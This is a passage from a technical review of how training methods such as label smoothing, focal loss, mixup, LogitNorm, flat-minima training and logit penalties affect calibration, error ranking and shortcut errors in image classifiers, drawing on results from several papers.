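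They also applied temperature scaling to the networks trained on one-hot labels, which lowered ECE to 2.1% on CIFAR-100 (at a temperature of 1.9) and 2.2% on ImageNet (at 1.4), slightly better than label smoothing. Since temperature scaling shrinks all logits uniformly and worked at least as well, the lower ECE from label smoothing is no reason to think that it affects errors differently from correct answers.

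A translation experiment in the same paper suggests that ECE was missing something. Label smoothing reduced the ECE of an English-to-German model from 5.6% to 1.9%, but the model's average cross-entropy on test data was worse than that of the model trained on one-hot labels, whatever temperature they applied to the latter. Since cross-entropy includes grouping loss as well as calibration loss, the probabilities have probably become less informative. (ECE looks only at the top prediction, so this isn't conclusive.)

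Focal loss and mixup also improve average calibration. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that focal loss cut ResNet110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 14.98% to 5.66%. DenseNet started at 8.00% and ended at 1.35%. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported smaller gains on CIFAR-10, where ECE was lower to begin with. ResNet110's ECE fell from 4.14% to 2.97% with mixup and to 1.60% with focal loss.

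### Telling errors from correct answers

The main question in both studies was whether better-calibrated confidence makes errors easier to detect. The researchers trained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), repeated every run three times, and changed only the training method. They used mixup with a Beta parameter of 0.2, label smoothing of 0.05, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$, and a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the absolute logits (an L1 penalty, where the previous section discussed an L2 penalty). The 2024 study added LogitNorm. It gives these AUROC values for separating correct answers from errors by confidence:

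| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| Mixup | 0.862 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.846 | 0.876 | 0.861 |
| Label smoothing | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.861 |
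| L1 logit penalty | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.849 |
| LogitNorm | 0.888 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.781 |

Of the 30 values for the five methods, 29 are lower than the corresponding value for standard training. The exception is focal loss with ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, where the gain of 0.005 is about as large as the variation between runs. Label smoothing performed worst on CIFAR-10. With DenseNet, it raised the chance that a random error has higher confidence than a random correct answer from about 7% to 17%. LogitNorm performed worst on CIFAR-100.

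The 2023 study found the same pattern in networks trained separately on a slightly smaller training set. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 0.025 to 0.089 across all six network designs tested on CIFAR-10. The smallest drops were in MobileNet and EfficientNet, two compact designs. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar decline on ImageNet. The two studies share most of their authors and their code, so neither is an independent replication of the other.

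On CIFAR-100, mixup and focal loss lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, which is too little to interpret with three runs per network. Each method was also tested at only one strength, taken from earlier calibration work, and a weaker setting might do less harm.

### Which errors move up the ranking

In their 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues also set a confidence threshold that 95% of a network's correct answers pass and measured what share of its errors pass too. Unlike AUROC, this measure shows where the errors are in the confidence ranking. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the share was 43.3% after standard training, 46.0% after label smoothing and 40.7% after mixup. At this lenient threshold, label smoothing is only slightly worse than standard training and mixup is slightly better, yet both have a lower AUROC than standard training, by 0.087 for label smoothing and 0.039 for mixup.

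Thresholds more lenient than this one can account for at most 0.028 of the drop under label smoothing, because they affect only the least confident 5% of correct answers. At least two-thirds of the drop must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where errors have moved up among the network's more confident predictions. This is a concern for minority-group errors, which are a problem precisely when the network is confident in them.

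We can also let the same networks answer only when their confidence is high enough, and average their error rates over all possible levels of coverage. This average also got worse, rising from 0.95% to 1.63% with mixup and to 2.59% with label smoothing. It depends partly on accuracy, which is why mixup appeared to help on CIFAR-100, where it lowered ResNet110's average from 8.9% to 8.7%. After we subtract the lowest value that each network's accuracy allows, the remainder rose from 5.0% to 5.3%, so mixup made this network more accurate without making its remaining errors easier to find.

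### Testing the explanation

In both studies, Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods improve calibration by lowering confidence on all examples, which erases information about how difficult each one is. They also point out that perfect calibration requires a mix of right and wrong predictions at every confidence level below 1, whereas perfect error detection requires that right and wrong predictions never have the same confidence.

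Some of their evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. In the 2023 study, they show that mixup and label smoothing reduce overall ECE but increase the ECE of correct answers taken alone. Accuracy among correct answers is always 100%, so their ECE is one minus their mean confidence. Any method that lowers this confidence, including temperature scaling, will increase their ECE, so the result can't show that errors have become harder to find.

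Comparing confidence distributions is more informative. After label smoothing, the distributions for right and wrong predictions overlap more. Zhu and colleagues examine this overlap at a confidence of 0.95 and interpret it as higher grouping loss. In their version of label smoothing, 0.95 is also the target for the true class. Training moves the confidence for every training image toward this value, so we should expect many test predictions there, including errors on images that resemble training images of the wrong class.

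If lower confidence were enough to cause the damage, temperature scaling should cause it too. The 2024 study includes this test, with results for standard-trained networks from the earlier study. We can compare them with the changes that label smoothing and focal loss produced in the same designs on CIFAR-10:

| Change in AUROC from standard training | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
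| Temperature scaling | −0.016 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| Label smoothing | −0.089 | −0.079 | −0.084 |
| Focal loss | −0.001 | −0.014 | −0.006 |

For the table, the researchers chose the temperature on held-out data. Fitting it to the test set instead raised AUROC by at most about 0.002.

Lowering all confidences by one rule therefore explains at most about a fifth of label smoothing's effect on the ranking. The rest must come from how training changes the logits, and a likely cause is that label smoothing produces different gradients on right and wrong predictions. The explanation may well be right that information is lost, but lower confidence alone does not cause the loss.

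Focal loss, by contrast, improved calibration in the same study while affecting the ranking about as little as temperature scaling did, so on these images it looks much like uniform shrinkage. Label smoothing was worse because it moved the confidence of errors closer to that of correct answers, or even above it. Neither method lowered confidence specifically on errors, which is what would help with minority errors.

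### Why LogitNorm finds unfamiliar images but not errors

LogitNorm had the lowest AUROC for separating correct answers from errors on CIFAR-100, although it is good at detecting unfamiliar images, the task it was designed for. In the 2024 study, with ResNet110, it raised the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar ones, such as street numbers and textures, from 0.742 to 0.825, but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.849 to 0.796.

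Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by deriving the best rejection rule for each task. To avoid errors, a classifier should reject an image when its most likely class has too low a probability. Such images lie between classes. To avoid unfamiliar images, it should reject images much more likely under the distribution of unfamiliar images than under that of familiar ones. Some of these lie far from every class, where a classifier may still give the nearest class a very high probability. A method that improves one rule may not improve the other, and it may lower confidence on familiar images that the network classifies correctly.

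A waterbird in a forest isn't unfamiliar in this sense, so LogitNorm's success in detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence that it would lower confidence on minority-group errors.

### Training for flat minima

The remedy in both studies changes the optimization but not the labels or how the loss function treats confidence. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a network at a flat minimum has a larger confidence gap between correct answers and errors, because changing the weights is less likely to overturn a correct prediction with a wide margin. They were also motivated by seeing AUROC fall late in ordinary training while test accuracy kept rising.

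The method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that increases the loss most, then updates the network using the gradient at the changed weights. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points late in training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, the combination raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941 and cut ECE from 3.83% to 0.45%, while accuracy stayed almost the same. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.874 and ECE fell from 14.98% to 2.30%, though accuracy improved by 2.3 points.

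The confidence distributions show that confidence fell on errors and stayed the same on correct answers, so a network can improve its calibration and its ranking of errors together. SAM and SWA also each raised AUROC when used alone. But they change other things about training besides flatness, so the results support the method more than the conjecture behind it.

The advantage persisted when some classes were rare in training, and when test images had added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, AUROC on CIFAR-10 with ResNet110 was 0.852, against 0.799 for standard training. Both tests are harder than the ordinary ones, but neither reproduces the minority-group problem, in which the combination of class and background is rare and the background suggests the wrong class.

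The tests with rare classes also exposed a weakness in CRL, a competing method that trains a network to be more confident on images it has classified correctly more often during training. This lets CRL use early errors even if the network later memorizes the images. With ordinary CIFAR-10 and ResNet110, CRL raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936. In three comparisons on CIFAR-10 with rare classes, its effect ranged from a gain of 0.008 to a loss of 0.005. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks learn rare classes poorly and give them low confidence even when the answer is right. Minority groups might pose the same difficulty.

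Both papers connect their remedy to shortcuts. They state that confident errors often come from spurious correlations between an image and the wrong class, and they cite theoretical work according to which flat minima reduce a network's dependence on irrelevant features. If this is right, there is reason to expect fewer confident errors on minority groups. However, none of the datasets labels shortcuts, so the researchers could not check whether the errors that became less confident were caused by them.

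### Linking confidence to the size of the object

Krothapalli and Abbott came closer to testing shortcuts by measuring confidence on images that contain only background. Their solution to random crops that miss the object, adaptive label smoothing, uses the object's share of the cropped image, $s$, as the target for the true class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. To soften the effect, they mix this target with the one-hot label:

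$$\text{target for the true class} = 1 - \beta(1-s)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the target is the ordinary label, and at $\beta = 1$ it depends entirely on the object's size, so if a dog fills a fifth of the crop, the target for "dog" is 0.2. Computing $s$ requires a box drawn around the object, which only 38% of the ImageNet training images have, so much of the work uses a subset of about 474,000 images. In one variant, about 15% of the training samples contained no object, and their target gave every class the same probability.

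The resulting networks' average confidence on background-only images was about one-tenth that of networks trained by other methods. The penalty depends on what is in the image, so ordinary label smoothing, which uses a fixed target, cannot be expected to have the same effect.

Whether low confidence on background-only images helps with minority errors depends on how the network achieves it. If the object and the background contribute separately to the logits, as they roughly did in the Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, low confidence on an empty forest means that the forest contributes little. The network would then be more likely to classify a waterbird in a forest correctly, and any error should be less confident. But the network could instead learn to lower its confidence only when no object is present, and still use the forest to decide between waterbird and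 landbird. Confidence on background-only images can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't measure error detection, because no prediction on such an image is correct.

The method might also make some correct answers harder to separate from errors, because it lowers the target for small objects, including those that a network recognizes easily. With only two classes, a target based on size alone can also favor the wrong class. If a waterbird takes up 30% of an image, the target is 0.3 for "waterbird" and 0.7 for "landbird". Krothapalli and Abbott mention that $\beta$ may need adjusting when there are few classes. From the formula, any $\beta$ up to 0.5 gives the true class the higher target as long as some of the object is visible.

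### Errors with and without a shortcut

The AUROC values from CIFAR and ImageNet combine shortcut errors with errors that have many other causes. A network makes a shortcut error when it misclassifies a cat because the cat is sitting where dogs usually sit, but it may also misclassify a cat because the picture is blurred or the cat looks like a dog.

The combined AUROC is a weighted average of the values for each kind of error, so a large change in a small category can have little effect on it. Suppose 10% of a network's errors are shortcut errors, with an AUROC of 0.70 against correct answers, and the other errors have an AUROC of 0.923. The combined value is 0.901, the same as for ResNet110 after standard training on CIFAR-10. If a new training method lowered the AUROC for shortcut errors to 0.40 and raised it for the others to 0.963, the combined value would be 0.907, the same as after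 focal loss. The combined value would improve slightly even though shortcut errors would now have higher confidence than most correct answers.

Conversely, label smoothing could have improved detection of shortcut errors despite its combined AUROC of 0.814, if the other 90% of errors had become much harder to find. These experiments give no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out requires a test set with marked groups.

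## Why label smoothing can leave errors ranked as more certain

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing makes errors harder to find because it holds down the largest logit more when the prediction is probably right than when it is probably wrong. Their argument is based on the gradients of the loss, which determine how each training step moves the logits. Lower confidence alone doesn't explain the effect, because temperature scaling also lowers confidence and did far less damage in the CIFAR-10 comparisons by Zhu and colleagues.

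### The push on the largest logit

Let $q_k$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class $k$, and $p_k$ the model's probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - q_k$. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit rises when the model's probability is too low and falls when it is too high. Label smoothing replaces $q_k$ with $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$. Subtracting the cross-entropy gradient from the label-smoothing gradient gives

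$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{LS}}}{\partial z_k} - \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Xia and colleagues call this difference the suppression gradient. The model's own probability has cancelled out. For the largest logit, $k$ is the predicted class, and its true probability is the chance that the prediction is right, $1 - P_{\mathrm{error}}$. The extra downward push on that logit is therefore

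$$\alpha(1 - P_{\mathrm{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The term $\alpha/K$ is the same for every logit, so it has no effect on the softmax. The other term depends on how reliable the prediction is. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is 0.0949 on a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.0399 on one with a 40% chance. If the network gives both predictions the same confidence, smoothing lowers the more reliable one faster. The difference between the two pushes is proportional to $\alpha$.

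This seems to conflict with the best fit under label smoothing, which keeps predictions in the right order. For the Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background, the extra push on the largest logit at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.048 for land backgrounds and 0.035 for water backgrounds, where its predictions are less reliable. The order of its best-fitting confidences still doesn't change, because the push has no effect once each prediction has reached its target.

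The explanation therefore works only if the network fits some images worse than others. Xia and colleagues assume this, which is reasonable for a large dataset. However, the gradient only gives the direction in which smoothing pushes the logits, and it doesn't prove that errors will be ranked as more certain when training ends.

### One-hot labels and memorized images

In practice, the true probabilities are unknown and training uses one-hot labels. The extra push on the largest logit then takes one of two values:

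$$\text{prediction right: } \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction wrong: } -\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing pushes the largest logit down by 0.05 when the prediction is right and up by 0.05 when it is wrong.

*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the same asymmetry by rewriting the loss. It shows that smoothing adds a penalty to the loss equal to $\alpha$ times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit. This penalty lowers the true class's logit, which is the largest logit when the network is right. When the network is wrong, lowering it puts the wrong class further ahead. The paper calls part of this effect "error amplification".

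Label smoothing still corrects errors, but less strongly than plain cross-entropy. Suppose a network misclassifies an image in a two-class task with 0.98 confidence. Cross-entropy pushes the true class's logit up by 0.98, and label smoothing of 0.1 pushes it up by 0.93. On a correct prediction at the same confidence, cross-entropy pushes the logit up by 0.02, while smoothing pushes it down by 0.03. Smoothing weakens the correction of a confident error by only about 5% but reverses the push on a confident correct answer, so most of the harm to the ranking probably comes from its effect on correct answers.

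Zhou and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet with separate parts of the smoothing term. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. Removing the error-amplification part left accuracy about the same, at 75.98%, while using that part alone gave 73.63%. But the part was much stronger in that last run than in ordinary label smoothing, because they averaged over only the logits larger than the true class's instead of dividing by all 1,000 classes.

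Their method, MaxSup, penalizes the largest logit whether the prediction is right or wrong, which removes the asymmetry. In repeated runs, it reached 76.49% accuracy, against 76.08% for label smoothing. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 0.145, against 0.158 for label smoothing and 0.260 for standard training. If the asymmetry damages the ranking of errors, MaxSup should rank them better than label smoothing does, but accuracy and ECE, which measures average calibration, can't test this.

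The asymmetry exists only while the network misclassifies some of its training images. Once it has memorized the minority images, the extra push on each image's largest logit is $\alpha - \alpha/K$. MaxSup would then make no difference, because its loss is the same as label smoothing's on correct predictions. The version of the derivation with true probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that the training loss is close to the loss on new data, which is false for a group that the network has memorized.

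Smoothing could still have an unequal effect early in training, before the network has memorized the minority examples. At that point, it weakens the correction of minority errors and limits the confidence of majority predictions. It is not known whether this early difference affects the final network.

Some evidence suggests that smoothing can damage the ranking even when a network makes few training errors. Xia and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs and found that smoothing made its errors harder to find, even though it didn't improve accuracy. Such networks usually end up classifying nearly all of their CIFAR-100 training images correctly. If this one did too, either the unequal push acted only earlier in training or something else contributed to the damage.

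### Runs that varied only the smoothing strength

For their main experiments, Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, to classify each pixel of street scenes from Cityscapes. For each network, they changed only $\alpha$ between runs. They left out mixup and similar augmentations, which also soften the labels. They tested on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 random pixels from each of 400 street scenes. The results here come from the 2025 revision of the paper, for which they retrained the models.

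They measured selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. When the models answered every image, the smoothed ones tended to make slightly fewer errors than the standard ones. As the threshold rose, the smoothed models did worse than the standard ones, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. With risk limited to 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had a coverage close to zero, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong. Replacing confidence with the entropy of the prediction gave very similar results.

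The vision transformer's training included sharpness-aware minimization, which had improved the ranking of errors in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Label smoothing made the ranking worse here too, so training for flat minima doesn't prevent this.

In one street scene, the standard and smoothed segmentation networks both labeled part of the sidewalk as road. This error was among the smoothed network's most certain predictions, while the standard network was much less certain of it. Both networks made the same error, so the difference can't come from a change in which pixels they misclassified, although this is only one example. More generally, the smoothed network was very certain across large areas and uncertain only near the edges of objects. When it misplaced an edge, it produced a strip of confident errors.

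Xia and colleagues also tested their explanation by comparing right and wrong predictions that had the same confidence. In the smoothed ResNet-50, the largest logit was higher on average for the wrong predictions, while in the standard network it was about the same for both. The vision transformer and the segmentation network showed the same pattern less clearly. We would expect this pattern if smoothing had held down the largest logit less on errors, but it could have other causes.

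### Photographs mixed with sketches

The experiment closest to a minority-group test adds images that the networks fit poorly. Xia and colleagues combined the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet-Sketch. The networks had trained only on photographs. The table shows the most confident 10% of each network's predictions on the combined set (9,088 images).

| Network | Training | Photographs | Errors on photographs | Sketches | Errors on sketches |
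|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| ResNet-50 | α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |
| Vision transformer | Cross-entropy | 8,529 | 90 (1.1%) | 559 | 35 (6.3%) |
| Vision transformer | α = 0.1 | 8,229 | 158 (1.9%) | 859 | 102 (11.9%) |
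| Vision transformer | α = 0.2 | 7,927 | 196 (2.5%) | 1,161 | 161 (13.9%) |
| Vision transformer | α = 0.3 | 7,618 | 254 (3.3%) | 1,470 | 294 (20.0%) |

For ResNet-50, smoothing of 0.1 raised the number of sketch errors in the top tenth from 74 to 296, and smoothing of 0.3 raised it to 647. Sketches' share of all errors in the top tenth rose from 44% to 71%. Both measures also rose for the vision transformer, but less sharply.

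Some of this increase may have occurred because smoothing moved sketches as a whole up the ranking, including those that the network classified correctly. The number of correctly classified sketches in ResNet-50's top tenth rose from 1,074 to 1,370 at $\alpha = 0.1$. When more sketches pass the cutoff, we should expect a higher error rate among them, even if their order hasn't changed. But errors made up 222 of the net increase of 518 sketches, or 43%, compared with 6.4% of the sketches that passed before smoothing. This steep rise suggests that errors also overtook correct sketches, although the counts can't prove it.

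The evidence is clearer for photographs. Fewer of them reached the top tenth after smoothing, yet the number of errors among those that did rose from 94 to 174. The cutoff was effectively stricter for photographs, so it would have removed errors if their order had stayed the same. The ranking must therefore have become worse among photographs too.

These figures all describe how the predictions rank by confidence. Smoothing may well have lowered the absolute confidence of the sketch errors, but they still moved up the ranking because the confidence of other predictions fell more.

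### Post-hoc logit normalization

Correcting the confidence score after training works better than making $\alpha$ negative to reverse the unequal push. Xia and colleagues show that a negative $\alpha$ leaves the loss with no minimum, and they couldn't get training to run stably.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, do this with post-hoc logit normalization, which changes none of the network's weights. They subtract the average logit $\bar z$ from each logit, divide by a measure of the vector's size, and use the largest result as the confidence score:

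$$s = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

At $p = 2$, the denominator is the ordinary length of the vector, as in LogitNorm. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest logits. Cattelan and Silva choose $p$ on held-out images, and fewer than 500 are enough on ImageNet. The score $s$ can improve the ranking, but it gives no information about calibration because it is not a probability.

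The researchers tested 84 trained ImageNet classifiers and found that normalization clearly improved the ranking for 58 of them. They scored ranking quality by the average risk over all coverage levels, scaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL improved from 0.440 to 0.169. Before normalization, no confidence threshold could bring its error rate down to 2%, but afterwards it could answer 55.3% of the images at that error rate. The older VGG16 got slightly worse, from 0.184 to 0.202. For such models, the researchers recommend keeping the ordinary softmax confidence.

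Cattelan and Silva found that the models that gained from normalization tended to be less confident, while models with very high confidences already ranked their errors well. They had expected normalization to help overconfident models. They suspected that training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup, were the cause. Xia and colleagues' results support this for label smoothing. With normalization, their smoothed models ranked errors about as well as their standard models, which changed little. They also found label smoothing in the public training code of several models that had ranked errors poorly, including EfficientNet-V2. These models' training recipes differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison of smoothed and standard models is better evidence.

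Some vision transformers that ranked errors very well may be counterexamples, because an earlier survey of ImageNet classifiers lists them as trained with label smoothing. Xia and colleagues checked the original papers and code but could not confirm that these models used it.

An example with ten classes shows why normalization can help. Suppose two predictions both have a confidence of 0.90. In prediction A, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.10 equally. This is close to the target for smoothing of 0.1, which is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. In prediction B, one rival class has 0.09 and the other eight share 0.01.

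| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the runner-up | 0.011 | 0.09 |
| Largest logit, after subtracting the average | 3.95 | 5.49 |
| Normalized score, p = 4 | 0.9997 | 0.971 |

The two predictions have the same ordinary confidence, but normalization ranks B lower because it has a strong competing class. At the same confidence, a larger top logit means that the remaining probability is concentrated on a few classes. The smoothed ResNet-50's errors had larger top logits than its correct answers at the same confidence, so normalization moves the errors down the ranking. In the standard network, right and wrong predictions with the same confidence had similar top logits, so normalization could not help separate them.

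Xia and colleagues prove that adding the same positive constant to a set of positive logits lowers the normalized score but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The logits in their networks include negative values and average about zero, so the proof doesn't apply directly. They therefore checked the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing and found that, among predictions with similar confidence, the normalized score generally fell as the largest logit rose.

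Cattelan and Silva argue instead that normalization helps because it ignores very unlikely classes, to which some models give too much probability. Xia and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why right and wrong predictions should differ. The example suggests that the two explanations are compatible. Smoothing trains a network to spread some probability evenly over all the other classes when its prediction is right. This spread lowers ordinary confidence, although in a smoothed network it may be a sign that the prediction is correct.

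With many classes, temperature scaling can make use of the same difference. When Cattelan and Silva chose the temperature that gave EfficientNet-V2-XL the best ranking, its score improved from 0.440 to 0.196, almost as much as with normalization. Choosing the temperature to fit the probabilities, as is usual, improved the score only to 0.351. So with a thousand classes, temperature scaling isn't always close to uniform shrinkage, and a fair comparison with a smoothed model should account for this.

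The gains also carried over to corrupted images, although Cattelan and Silva had tuned the method only on clean ones. At the second of five corruption levels, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. By answering only when confident, it could regain 80.8% accuracy while answering for 52.3% of the images with ordinary confidence and 58.6% with normalization.

Normalization didn't remove all confident errors, however. In one street scene, the standard and smoothed segmentation networks both misclassified a large part of the strip between the lanes, apparently because its texture changed. Both still assigned high confidence to much of this error after normalization. Normalization can undo damage caused by smoothing, but we shouldn't expect it to reveal errors that a standard network makes with equal confidence, which may include many shortcut errors.

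### From sketches to minority groups

Unlike minority-group images, the sketches are in a style that was absent from training, and they lack the color and texture of photographs. A photograph of a waterbird in a forest has a background that points to a particular wrong class. During training, smoothing held down the "landbird" logit on images with such backgrounds. If the network relies mainly on the background, that logit will also be held down for the waterbird. There is less reason to expect this for a sketch, so we can't infer from the increase in sketch errors how large the effect on minority errors would be, or whether there would be one.

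The number of classes also differs, but the gradient argument still holds with two classes, and Xia and colleagues tested three such tasks. They trained small networks to predict the outcome of a bank's marketing calls and whether visitors to an online shop would buy something, and a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In all three, the smoothed models had a higher average risk over all coverage levels. Their accuracy was similar on the first two tasks and higher on the film reviews, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the higher risk.

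But the smoothing in these tests was unusually strong. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the targets were 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0.95 and 0.05 at the common setting of 0.1. The effect was smaller on the bank and shopping data than on images, even though the researchers trained on only 20% of the data to make the tasks harder. They caution that these models made few errors and that the curves could change from run to run. The tests show that smoothing can damage the ranking with two classes, but not that it would do so on Waterbirds or CelebA at ordinary strengths.

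Post-hoc logit normalization wouldn't help on those two-class benchmarks. It relies on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, and here there is only one other class. Subtracting the average makes the two logits sum to zero, so normalizing cancels their size, as it did with LogitNorm, and every image gets the same score. Temperature scaling can't change the order of two-class predictions, so neither method could repair the ranking if label smoothing made minority errors harder to find.

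## Whether limiting logits weakens reliance on the shortcut

A penalty would do more than lower confidence if it made a network rely less on the background and more on the bird. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues make the strongest case that penalizing logits can do this in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They argue that a feature the network learns quickly can keep it from learning others, and that an L2 penalty on the logits counteracts this.

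### How one feature starves another

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient on the logit gap for each training image has size $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class. It falls from about 0.5 at the start of training to 0.02 once $p_y$ reaches 0.98, and from then on the image contributes little to further learning.

Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds learns the background first, and this alone lets it give the true class a probability of 0.98 on all 4,555 majority images. On the 240 minority images, where the background is misleading, it gives the true class 0.02. Each image pushes the network toward learning the bird with a strength of one minus the true class's probability. Summed over the training set, this push has fallen from about 2,400 at the start to 326. The minority images supply 72% of what remains, and that share also disappears if the network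 memorizes them.

Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation. They demonstrate it on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. When the crescents overlap slightly horizontally, a small network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them, the network uses the horizontal coordinate almost exclusively. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but the logit penalty did.

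The proof covers a simplified case with two classes, two weakly linked features, and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. With weight decay, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. But the features in the proof are mathematical directions in the training data, and they need not correspond to recognizable things like a bird or a forest.

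### What the logit penalty changes

The remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with the L2 logit penalty described earlier. Let $\alpha_i = 1-p_y$ be the remaining push from training image $i$. In the simplified case, training settles where

$$\text{weight decay: } \log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j M_{ij}\,\alpha_j \qquad\qquad \text{logit penalty: } \log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}$$

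The number $M_{ij}$ measures how much a training step on image $j$ helps the network with image $i$. With weight decay, each image's final influence on the network depends on a sum over all the others, so thousands of images that share a background can determine how much the network learns from the rest. The logit penalty removes this sum, so each image's influence depends only on that image.

Pezeshki and colleagues also explain the idea informally. A network can lower the loss on an image by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Relying more on the existing feature also raises the network's confidence on every other image with that feature, which increases the penalty. Learning a new feature avoids that increase.

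We can check this reasoning with the earlier two-class example, in which a shortcut part $a$ and a core part $b$ give majority images a logit gap of $a+b$ and minority images a gap of $b-a$. The second equation has the same solution for every image, a gap of 2.94 at $\lambda = 0.017$. Both groups can have this gap only if $a = 0$ and $b = 2.94$, so the best fit does not use the background. Label smoothing of 0.1 sets the same target gap, so the argument should apply to it too.

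Memorization undermines the argument. If the network can add a memorized part $c$ to the gap of each minority training image, both groups reach a gap of 2.94 whenever $a + b = 2.94$ and $c = 2a$. A network that ignores the background then has the same penalized loss as one that relies on it heavily and memorizes the minority images. The network and the optimizer determine which solution training reaches, so we can't predict from the theory alone whether the penalty will help on Waterbirds or CelebA.

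### Colored digits

An experiment on handwritten digits gives some direct evidence that the penalty can change which features a network uses. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit was red or green. The color matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy.

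Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and training with the logit penalty reached 68.4%. A network trained on gray digits reached 73.0%. The penalty's gain over standard training can't come from shrinking all logits by the same factor, because that is temperature scaling, which never changes a prediction.

Pezeshki and colleagues then removed the digits and left only the color. Both networks were right 9.4% of the time, because they had learned to rely on color, which was now paired with the wrong label. The average entropy of their predictions was 0.00 after standard training and 0.41 with the penalty. For two classes, an entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.86 if entropy is measured in nats, or 0.92 if it is measured in bits. The penalized network was therefore less confident in its shortcut errors, but still quite confident.

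In the additive example's terms, the color still contributed to the gap, but the shape now contributed enough to outweigh it on most test digits. Reducing confidence specifically on errors would require this shift in relative contributions. But the researchers didn't compare confidence on errors with confidence on correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that errors became easier to find.

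They also tuned every method on the test images, as is usual for this task, and warn that the result only shows that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. Tuning on the test images matters a great deal here because accuracy on the training images fell from 91.1% to 70.0% with the penalty, so someone who had only images like those in training would have had reason to reject the setting. More encouragingly, the best setting in the search switched the penalty on at step 450, when ordinary overfitting began, and one can detect that without the test images.

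### The CelebA result

The most impressive result for spectral decoupling comes from the standard CelebA task of telling blond from dark hair. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each method. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO, which uses group labels during training to give more weight to the group with the highest loss, reached 87.78% worst-group accuracy and 91.76% average accuracy. The penalty came close to these results without group labels, which suggests that it did far more than lower confidence.

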